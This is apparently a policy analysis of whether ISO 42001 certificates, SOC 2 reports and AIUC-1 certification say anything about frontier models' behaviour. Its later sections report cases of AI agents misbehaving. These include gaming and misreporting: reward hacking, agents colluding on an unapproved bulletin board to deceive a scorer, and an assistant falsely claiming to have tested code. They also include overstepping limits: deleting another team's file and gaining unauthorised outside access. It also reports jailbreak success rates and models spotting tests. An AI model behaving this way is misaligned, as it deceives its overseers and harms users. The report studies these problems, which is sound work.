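- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing management systems, or three full audits, within the past five years

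Each auditor must also be able to apply knowledge of AI. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, algorithms, software development, data quality and bias, and the kind of AI the client uses. A certifier can bring in technical experts to fill gaps, but they can't act as auditors, and an auditor must accompany them.

These requirements are sensible for someone who audits a company's procedures, but they are a low bar for someone who judges tests of a frontier model. The year "related to AI systems" could presumably be spent training language models or managing a company's purchase of a chatbot. During a transition period, team leaders can also count experience of ISO 27001 audits in place of ISO 42001 audits, because so few people had done ISO 42001 audits.

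NABCB's checklist does not require auditors to test a model. Auditors must use interviews, observation and records, and may use other methods. They could watch the client's staff repeat an evaluation or bring in an expert to run a new one, but neither is required. If the client wants to withhold source code or data as confidential, the certifier must decide whether it can audit properly without them. If it can't, it must not proceed until the client arranges access.

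The requirement that comes closest to an evaluator's work is that the audit team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. That takes real skill, but the team starts with evidence that something went wrong. An evaluator often has to look for a problem that nobody has noticed, in a model that may not have it. (ISO has separate standards for certifying individuals and accrediting laboratories, which may suit evaluators better.)

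AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic all announced their certificates before ISO published ISO 42006, its first AI-specific requirements for auditors. Their first auditors may still have been excellent.

### Reading the developers' certificates

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO 42001 certificates in 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the six companies that agreed to hire external auditors. The other three, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not on CEPA's list, which may be incomplete.

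The certificates are short. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, gives the standard, the dates (21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028) and the version of the statement of applicability. The most important part of a certificate is the scope, because auditors may have examined very different things at two organisations certified to the same standard. For example, LRQA (2025) certified ANS, a British technology firm, as a user of Copilot, another company's AI tool, and for helping customers use AI.

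OpenAI's scope is much wider. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its management system covers the AI models and products that it offers to consumers and businesses, and the company's role is "an AI producer and AI provider". OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives a narrower scope for the company's ISO 27001 certificate, which covers the API (the service through which developers use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The free version of ChatGPT is therefore within the scope of the AI certificate but outside the scope of the security certificate.

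The description of OpenAI's roles is less clear. In ISO's vocabulary, a producer is roughly a company that develops AI, and a provider supplies it to others. OpenAI doesn't list the role of user, which is the role on ANS's certificate. But OpenAI's staff use its models, and Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine such internal use as one source of risk. "Producer" may cover some of this use, but a buyer who cares about it should ask OpenAI which internal uses the auditors examined.

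The issuer and dates of Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate are easier to establish than its scope. Anthropic announced the certificate on 13 January 2025, so on the usual cycle it will need to renew around the start of 2028. It lists ISO 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the standard but doesn't give the scope, so a buyer needs to read the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center.

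The other developers also chose different scopes. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft included its Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, among them OpenAI's. AWS began with four services. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* describes a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite models.

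A buyer can infer from a valid certificate that the certifier examined a sample of the company's work within the certificate's scope and concluded that its management system met the standard. Some of the companies' descriptions suggest more. Google Cloud describes the Gemini app itself as certified, and Microsoft announced in a headline that its models had achieved certification. Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of its framework. A reader could easily conclude that the auditors found the models behave as intended, but the auditors may have established only that Anthropic has a process for checking this.

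ISO has rules to prevent this misunderstanding. Under ISO 17021-1, a client may not refer to its certificate in a way that implies the certifier has certified a product. ISO 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products. A product would need a separate certification scheme, which ISO notes could use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating work.

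### When a careful release goes wrong

A developer might have a coding assistant that sometimes tells users it has tested their code when it hasn't. The developer's procedure allows a release if this happens in no more than 1% of trial jobs and a named executive accepts the remaining risk. Staff run 2,000 trials, all of them short, and find 12 false reports, or 0.6%, and the executive signs. After the release, the assistant makes false reports in 8% of jobs that last over an hour.

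To record a nonconformity, an auditor has to identify a requirement that the company failed to meet. The bad behaviour is not enough by itself, so the outcome depends on what else the auditor finds.

| What the auditor finds | Nonconformity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the procedure and the right executive accepted the risk | Not on this evidence | The company kept to its own rule, and ISO 42001 sets no maximum rate of false reports |
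| The executive signed a week after the release | Yes | The company broke its own procedure |
| Users complained for two months and nobody investigated | Yes | The company failed to act on signs of a fault |
| The company investigated, corrected the assistant and added long jobs to its trials | Probably not | The company corrected the fault as the standard requires, although it had already misled users |
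| The company had a target of accurate reports in 99% of all jobs, but missed it for months and did nothing | Probably | Auditors have to consider whether the company achieved its objectives and whether its system works |

The case is harder if the auditor looks at the trials themselves. ISO 42001 requires a way of assessing risk that can produce valid results, and an auditor could argue that trials made up only of short jobs were not valid for an assistant that people use for long ones. That would be a good reason to record a nonconformity, but someone has to notice the problem first. An experienced evaluator would probably ask early on how the trial jobs compared with real ones, while an auditor with one year of AI experience might accept the trials after seeing 2,000 results, a rate below the limit and the right signature.

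The company also chooses the limit on false reports. Even at 0.6%, an assistant that does a million jobs a day would make 6,000 of them. If the company had allowed 20%, the auditor could ask whether it had considered the harm to users and its legal obligations, but could not point to a lower number in the standard. A company with a lenient limit may have an easier audit than one that promised its users more and fell short.

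### What a certificate is still good for

The case of the coding assistant also shows why certification is useful. The company knows which executive accepted the risk and has the trial results on file, so an investigator can quickly find that nobody tested the assistant on a long job. The company must then look for the cause and correct it, and an external auditor will check within about a year whether it did. Without such a system, staff might spend weeks working out who approved the release.

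Outside evaluators could also send complaints to the certifier. When it receives a complaint about a certified company, the certifier must consider whether the management system is working, and it may audit the company at short notice. An evaluator who discovered the 8% rate could therefore send the certifier evidence about the model that its auditors might not have found themselves. The public might not hear much about what followed, because audit reports are normally confidential.

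A certificate is weaker evidence that the company's own testers are competent. ISO 42001 requires a company to decide what competence its staff need for work that affects its AI, and to keep evidence that they have it. An auditor can check that the head of testing meets the job description the company wrote.

Companies with ISO 42001 certificates should find parts of the White House accord easier to carry out, since they already have internal audits, reviews by senior managers and yearly external audits. But the accord calls for monitoring of specific dangers, such as chemical threats, and ISO 42001 doesn't require controls for any of them by name. If a developer offers its certificate as evidence that it does this monitoring, the board committee should ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the latest audit report, and check whether the auditors examined the monitoring.

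## SOC 2 attestation

A SOC 2 report gives a customer far more detail than an ISO certificate. It lists the company's controls, describes how an accountant tested them and shows which tests found problems. But an accountant can write a thorough report on an AI company without running its model.

### Why SOC 2 is an opinion

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which date from 2011. SOC 2 is for companies that handle other people's data, such as cloud providers. The examination has no pass mark and produces no certificate, though many of these companies call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* adds that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, although sellers of software for the process often promise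 it.

The accountant gives a professional opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and whether its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The opinion can be favourable except on one point. It concerns the past, and unlike an ISO certifier, a SOC 2 accountant has no duty to keep monitoring the company after signing, so customers usually ask for a new report each year.

The AICPA restricts a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the service to understand it. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) gives customers, suppliers, regulators and directors as examples. An AI company could therefore show its report to the board committee required by the White House accord but couldn't post it online. A shorter version for the public, called SOC 3, leaves out the detailed tests and results.

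### Following one release approval

A developer that sells access to a model might have a rule that no new version reaches customers until the head of safety has read the evaluation results and approved the release in the company's ticket system.

Management first writes a description of the service, the people and technology behind it, and the controls. The release rule might be one line among a hundred in that description. Management also signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The accountant then judges the description against one set of criteria and the controls against another, the Trust Services Criteria, as Blanco-Best (2022) explained in a written statement published by the US Department of Labor.

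The Trust Services Criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to add. One of the security criteria is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software, and the release rule would help a developer meet it. The criterion doesn't specify who should approve a new model or what the test results should be. According to TechTarget's *SOC 2 System and Organization Controls 2*, the criteria depend on the organisation's own stated objectives, so a developer has much the same freedom to set its own standards as under ISO 42001.

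Next, the accountant asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. If any engineer can release a version without a ticket, the design may be too weak. For a Type 1 report, the accountant stops here and gives an opinion on the description and the design at a single date, such as 30 June. This suits a young company with no history to examine, but it doesn't show whether staff followed the rule in the months before that date.

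A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant asks for a list of all releases from 1 January to 30 June. A good accountant takes this list from the deployment logs, because a list of approval tickets would omit any release that nobody approved. The logs list fourteen releases, few enough to check them all. (For a control that operates thousands of times, the accountant would check a sample.) The right person approved thirteen of the fourteen before release. The other was an urgent fix that an engineer released on a Saturday night and the head of safety approved on Monday.

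The report lists the late approval as an exception, and management can add an explanation. The accountant then decides how much the exceptions matter, with four possible outcomes.

| Opinion | Meaning | What might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects | One late approval, with other controls over urgent fixes working |
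| Qualified | The same, except for a specific and serious problem | Six of the fourteen releases had no approval, and no other control made up for it |
| Adverse | Serious problems affect so much of the system that the overall opinion is unfavourable | Approvals, access limits and monitoring all failed repeatedly |
| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The company had deleted its deployment logs |

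*SOC 2 Report*, a guide for businesses, associates an unqualified opinion with "no significant exceptions". A report can therefore give an unqualified opinion on its first page and still list several exceptions later. A customer worried about model releases should read the test result for the control that covers them.

### Approval and good judgment

Suppose the ninth release was poorly evaluated. Staff gave the model twenty attempts to break into a simulated network but forgot to give it a command line. It failed every time, and the head of safety approved the release four minutes after receiving the results.

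The accountant checks the ticket and finds the right name, the evaluation file and an approval time before the release. The approval met the rule, so the report lists no exception. An experienced evaluator would have seen that the test was nearly worthless. The accountant might question the four minutes and ask for evidence that the head of safety read the file, but reading it would not have improved the test.

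The company could tighten its rule by requiring a second evaluator to confirm that the model had suitable tools. The accountant could then check for the second signature, but would still depend on that evaluator's judgment. An accountant may also bring in a technical specialist, after considering whether the specialist is competent and objective. A specialist might well notice the missing command line. But the criteria concern whether the company tests and approves its changes. They contain no standard for how well a hacking evaluation must bring out a model's abilities.

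SOC 2 is one kind of attestation, and accountants can examine other subjects if they have suitable criteria. The AICPA's standards require criteria to be relevant, objective and complete, and to allow reasonably consistent measurement. An accountant could easily examine a claim that the head of safety approved every release beforehand, but not a claim that every release was wise, because two competent people could look at the same evidence and disagree.

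### What qualifies the person who signs

Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report. State boards of accountancy license CPAs, who must have a degree and supervised experience and pass the national CPA exam. Since 2024, every candidate has taken three core sections, on auditing, financial accounting and tax, and chosen a fourth from three options. One option covers information systems, including SOC engagements, but a candidate who chooses tax planning instead gets the same licence.

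Someone who signs a SOC 2 report therefore doesn't have to pass a technical exam, beyond whatever technology appears in the core papers. Professional standards require the team to be competent for the job, but the firm decides whether it is. Many firms employ people with security certificates, and a customer can ask about them.

The independence rules are much more specific. Broadly, an accountant can't own shares in the client, make management decisions for it or accept a fee that depends on the result. AI evaluators have no equivalent binding rules, though the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposed the same ban on result-based fees. The client still chooses and pays the accountant. The Journal of Accountancy warns that an accountant's independence may come into question if a software company refers clients to the accountant and promises those clients favourable results.

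Firms also undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which outside accountants examine a selection of their work. If the reviewers find careless work, the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review completed engagements. A state board can discipline accountants or revoke their licences, but no comparable body can stop a careless AI evaluator from working.

Accountants have used these strengths to argue for a larger role in AI. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the AICPA, called accountants "uniquely positioned" to help close the trust gap. This is plausible for checking whether a company kept its promises, but much less plausible for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, because a person can become a licensed accountant without ever having tried to do that.

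### The Delve allegations

Even checking controls can be done badly. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) discussed the consequences of low-quality SOC reports, and in February 2026 Journal of Accountancy described firms that appeared to sell the same report repeatedly. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the journal that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find only the client's logo changed. Some software companies referred customers to small accounting firms and advertised thousands of reports a year, which left little time for each one.

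The following month, an anonymous writer or group called DeepDelver, in *Delve*, accused the compliance software company Delve of providing fake compliance. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially identical, including their grammatical errors. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that DeepDelver also alleged that some audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence. Delve denied the claims, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

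All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak claimed no security incidents. Cyber Matters finds this close to miraculous, but if each company independently had a 1% chance of an incident serious enough to report, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them had one. The shared errors are stronger evidence, though templates could explain a lot of the shared wording. The alleged timing is the most serious point, because using a template could not justify writing a conclusion about June in May.

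The AICPA said in a notice in *System and Organization Controls* that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards, worked without a licence or failed to enrol in peer review, and said it refers unlicensed firms to state boards.

The AICPA then alerted peer reviewers in May 2026 that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines seem unreasonable, reviewers may take about five files from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Identical ones suggest that the firm did not tailor its work to each client. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact review leaders early whenever a firm did SOC 2 work. In some cases, a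 subject expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions. The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality.

Comparing files is a sensible way to catch copying and takes little effort, but it is less likely to catch an accountant who writes five different reports and asks the wrong questions in each. Asking the wrong questions may be the more common failure among AI evaluators, since the few organisations that test frontier models tend to design new tests for each model.

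### Adding AI to the criteria

The AICPA has proposed adding AI to the Trust Services Criteria, with new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, attempts to manipulate prompts, poisoned data, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, a year after the six companies in the White House accord are due to have hired their auditors. Firms could adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for management's description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

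The new points of focus would give accountants a reason to ask about things they might otherwise miss. But a point of focus is guidance on how to meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as the company and its auditor conclude that the controls materially meet the criterion. An accountant who asks about model monitoring will learn whether the company has any, and perhaps whether staff respond to alerts, but not whether the monitoring would catch deception.

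### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership that includes tests of AI systems. Its partner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

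Three groups of people do the work.

| Part | Who does it | What they examine | What qualifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 examination | A CPA firm | The company's controls over its system | Licence, independence rules and peer review |
| AIUC-1 audit | A firm accredited by AIUC | Policies, production code, configuration and logs | AIUC's accreditation, which includes a witnessed audit |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | AIUC | How the agent responds to attacks and difficult requests | AIUC decides |

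Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation while AIUC's witness audit of its work is under way. Sensiba says an agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), whose audit software holds the certificate, says the scenarios come from real incidents and an agent's behaviour is tested at least quarterly. BSI audits only governance, policies, processes and operational controls. None of these three accounts mentions an exam for the auditors or a qualification for AIUC's own testers.

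AIUC gives an example in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An agent might try to issue a refund without permission. The company is supposed to restrict which payment tools the agent can use, limit the size or number of transactions and keep a log. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. An auditor can inspect the settings and the log. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, to see whether the restrictions hold.

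SOC 2 and ISO 42001 don't require anyone to do this last part, so AIUC-1 is an improvement for a company buying a customer-service agent. It would help less with a frontier model, because testing one deployment doesn't show how the model would behave in others. If a spending limit blocks the agent's attempt to issue a £5,000 refund, the buyer learns that the limit works, but not what the model would do with different tools and no limit. AIUC makes the converse point in the same submission, arguing that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. The certificate holders that KPMG names alongside itself, including Harvey and Cursor, sell products for jobs such as legal work and programming.

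Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society categories, and tells buyers to look at the testing behind them. A reader worried about severe harm would probably look at those categories first. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The vendor may have changed the model since the audit, and AIUC's submission lists a new model version among the changes that may call for reassessment.

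AIUC has an unusually large commercial interest in the scheme. It writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies they rated. AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a frontier developer. Schellman says AIUC's founders include experts from Anthropic, and *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) names Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann among the investors in AIUC's $15 million seed round. Desai, whose firm, Schellman, was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor, calls the joint offering a promising step.

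AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them careful, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. This argument is good when applied to ordinary business losses, such as mistaken refunds, where claims are frequent enough to show an insurer that its tests are too easy. It applies only if the vendor buys the insurance, and only up to the policy limit. If a certified system helped someone cause a disaster costing billions, most of the loss would probably fall on other people, so AIUC has much less financial reason to check for that risk.

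## Do these credentials support claims about model behaviour?

AIUC-1 comes closest of these schemes to testing a frontier model, and even AIUC tests one agent in one deployment. A developer with several credentials might still argue that they add up, because a company with sound security, careful managers and accurate records is surely more likely to build a model that behaves well. The case against relying on this has three premises:

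1. A credential supports claims about what its issuer examined.
2. The issuers of these credentials examine security skill, firms, management systems or controls.
3. No dependable rule leads from facts about those things to what a model will do.

If all three are true, none of these credentials can certify a model's behaviour. A credential might still be weak evidence about a model, and it might be good evidence that its holder knows how to measure a model's behaviour.

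### Evidence about things nobody examined

The first premise applies even to direct tests of a model. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models with cyber safeguards off. It warned that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

People often rely on indirect evidence. A diner who sees a top hygiene rating in a restaurant window reasonably expects not to get ill, although the inspector came months ago and did not check the food served that night. The expectation is reasonable because inspectors know how dirty kitchens make people ill, and a dirty kitchen is unlikely to get the top rating.

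The second condition matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of frontier models cheat often, and that 95% of the others come from developers with an ISO certificate. If only 10% of the models that cheat often came from certified developers, learning that a model's developer had a certificate would reduce the chance that the model cheats often from 30% to about 4%. If 90% of them did, the chance would fall only to about 29%. So a certificate is good evidence only if badly behaved models rarely come from certified developers. A buyer can't learn the real percentages from the certificate.

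The first premise therefore needs a small amendment, because a credential can support a claim about something its issuer didn't examine if there is a known link between the credential and that thing. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise.

### Schemes that do test AI

The second premise no longer holds for some schemes, such as AIUC-1, and other proposals go further. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims or requirements, and for a government body that would approve AI systems before release.

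This objection succeeds, so the premise should cover only CREST's and OffSec's credentials, ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports. However, a scheme that tests models still has to state which claims its tests support. For example, a verification organisation might truthfully certify that one version of a model refused all 5,000 of the organisation's requests for help making a nerve agent. A buyer would like to know that the model won't help anyone make one, which is a much broader claim. Whether the test result supports that claim depends on how well the evaluators chose the 5,000 requests.

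The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of the AI hiring tools themselves but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### How aviation connects process to product

Aviation is the best counterexample to the third premise. Passengers trust aircraft they have never seen tested, partly because regulators approve the processes and license the people. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, the factory's system for building it and each finished aircraft. It also certifies pilots and mechanics. Several of these approvals closely resemble an ISO certificate or a tester's qualification.

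But aviation has links between the approved process and the aircraft in service, and only some of those links have good counterparts in AI.

| Link | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the design to how the product behaves | Engineers calculate the loads on a wing, then bend a real one to check | Evaluators test the finished model, but nobody can calculate its behaviour from the training plan |
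| From the tested product to every copy | The factory checks parts and assembly against the approved design | The company can copy the model's files exactly |
| From the test conditions to ordinary use | Limits on speed and weight, and trained pilots who observe them | Usage rules and filters, but users may ask for almost anything |
| From faults in use to corrections | Operators report defects, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type | The company monitors use and can withdraw a model quickly |

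The second link, from one copy of a product to the next, is stronger in AI than in aviation, because copies of a model can be identical while aircraft from the same factory always differ slightly. The first link, from the procedure to the product's behaviour, has a serious gap. Nobody can read a company's training procedure and work out how often the resulting model will mislead its users, whereas an engineer can estimate from drawings how far a wing will bend. An auditor who approves the training procedure has therefore learned little about the model.

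Someone might reply that aviation also relies on process where testing is impossible. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours. Regulators therefore examine how engineers wrote critical software. The engineers must list the requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and show that their tests exercised the code.

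This is process evidence about behaviour, and people trust their lives to it every day. It works because an engineer can identify the lines of code that stop the landing gear from retracting on the runway. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet identify the ones that stop it from misleading a customer and show that they will always do so. If researchers who study models' internals learn to do this, the third premise will become much weaker.

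Even in aviation, credentials do not guarantee that a safety claim is correct. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond quickly if a new flight-control system wrongly pushed the nose down. The company had an approved process and the pilots had licences, but the assumption was wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the type around the world.

### Two Google models

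The third premise can be checked against data. If a certificate reliably indicated model behaviour, models from one certified developer should behave in broadly similar ways, at least on a serious matter such as cheating.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

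Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent might tamper with the program that scores it or cross a boundary it was supposed to respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

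Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst of the 20 scores. The scores are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size can't explain the gap of almost 55 percentage points between the two Gemini models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

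The scope of Google's ISO 42001 certificate lists products, such as the Gemini app. It presumably covers both models if Google offers both through those products, but a buyer would have to ask Google to confirm this. If so, the same certificate covers an agent that cheats in one run out of twelve and an agent that cheats in most runs. If it covers only one model, a buyer of the other has no certificate to rely on.

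More charitably, Google announced 3.8 Flash in September and Gray Swan's entry for Neon is dated 18 November, so Google may have noticed the cheating and corrected it, as ISO 42001 requires of a company that finds a fault. The better score could even be a sign that the management system works. But a later correction would not have helped someone who chose 3.8 Flash in September because of the certificate.

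It is hard to conclude much from comparing developers, because there are so few. The seven best scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both hold ISO 42001 certificates. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and neither xAI nor SpaceX is on CEPA's list of certificate holders. But the model in last place comes from a certified developer. Any pattern might only show that some companies put more work into both paperwork and training.

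A better objection is that knowing who developed a model helps predict its behaviour, with or without a certificate. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The first two rates would have predicted the third fairly well.

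But that guess would rest on measurements of earlier models, and a buyer who had only OpenAI's certificates could not have made it. The pattern is also unreliable. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks cheating depends substantially on the techniques used to train a model, as well as on its capability. A developer can change those techniques between models without changing anything an ISO auditor would examine.

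Google publishes evidence about individual models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, independent external testing, and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. For someone worried about Argon's behaviour, the report is a more sensible place to start than any certificate.

Evidence about the company still has some value. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because harm can come from stolen model files or from a model that the company uses only internally. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They are mainly concerned with evaluators who test a model and then declare the company safe, but a reader who declares a model safe because its company holds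 a certificate makes the same mistake in reverse.

### What a clean sample shows

Auditors and evaluators both work from samples, so it might seem that a sample of a model's behaviour should be as convincing as a sample of approval tickets. The arithmetic is the same for both. If something fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

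$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Samples with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 113,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 9,900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

For large samples the bound is close to $3/n$, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many samples.

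Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a company closes people's accounts on time when they leave. The accountant picks 25 of last year's 400 leavers at random and finds no late closures, which gives an upper bound of 11% on the share of accounts closed late. That bound is weak, but it may be enough if the company has other controls that would catch a forgotten account. It is valid because the accountant draws at random from a complete list, and it would hold even if the late closures all happened in the week that the administrator was ill. The accountant's conclusion concerns those 400 departures, which have already happened.

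A buyer wants to know how a model will behave in future uses. No list of those uses exists, so the evaluator cannot sample them at random and has to write test scenarios and hope that they resemble what users will do.

The samples may also be less independent than they look. If a model never cheated in five runs of each of 25 scenarios, treating the 125 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 2.4% on its cheating rate. But if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound is 11.3%, the same as for one run per scenario. The right figure is probably between the two.

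Agents can influence one another too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator who tested such agents one at a time would underestimate how often they cheat in a group.

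Keeping agents isolated from one another is difficult. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Because the agents were communicating, it would have been a mistake to count them as 1,200 independent samples.

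Attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-turn attacks on models with attacks that continue over several turns of a conversation. Over several turns, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For some other models the rate fell, so an evaluator can't estimate the multi-turn rate by multiplying the single-turn rate by a fixed factor. The average failure rate also matters much less once an attacker posts a working prompt online.

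A model's settings can affect test results as much as the attack does. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and kept the rest of the evaluation the same, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points. A customer using a product built on that model might not know which setting the vendor had chosen.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In that case, increasing the number of samples from 300 to 30,000 would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests it recognises.

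Very rare failures are easy to miss even in a large collection of real records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If each incident took up one transcript, someone who read 30,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about an even chance of missing all three.

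The scan had also left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. Failures like these come in clusters, so a sample that excluded this partner's tests would have missed all four, however large it was.

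### Three-year certificates and new models

Even a very good sample of a model's behaviour covers only one version of the model, and models change much faster than the three-year cycle of an ISO certificate or an OSCP+.

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, its third Flash release in six weeks (Plumb, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*). It published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Gray Swan's entries for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon are dated 10, 12 and 18 November. That makes at least seven models in about seventeen weeks, not counting the cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash. At that rate, Google would release about 21 models a year and more than 60 during the life of one ISO certificate.

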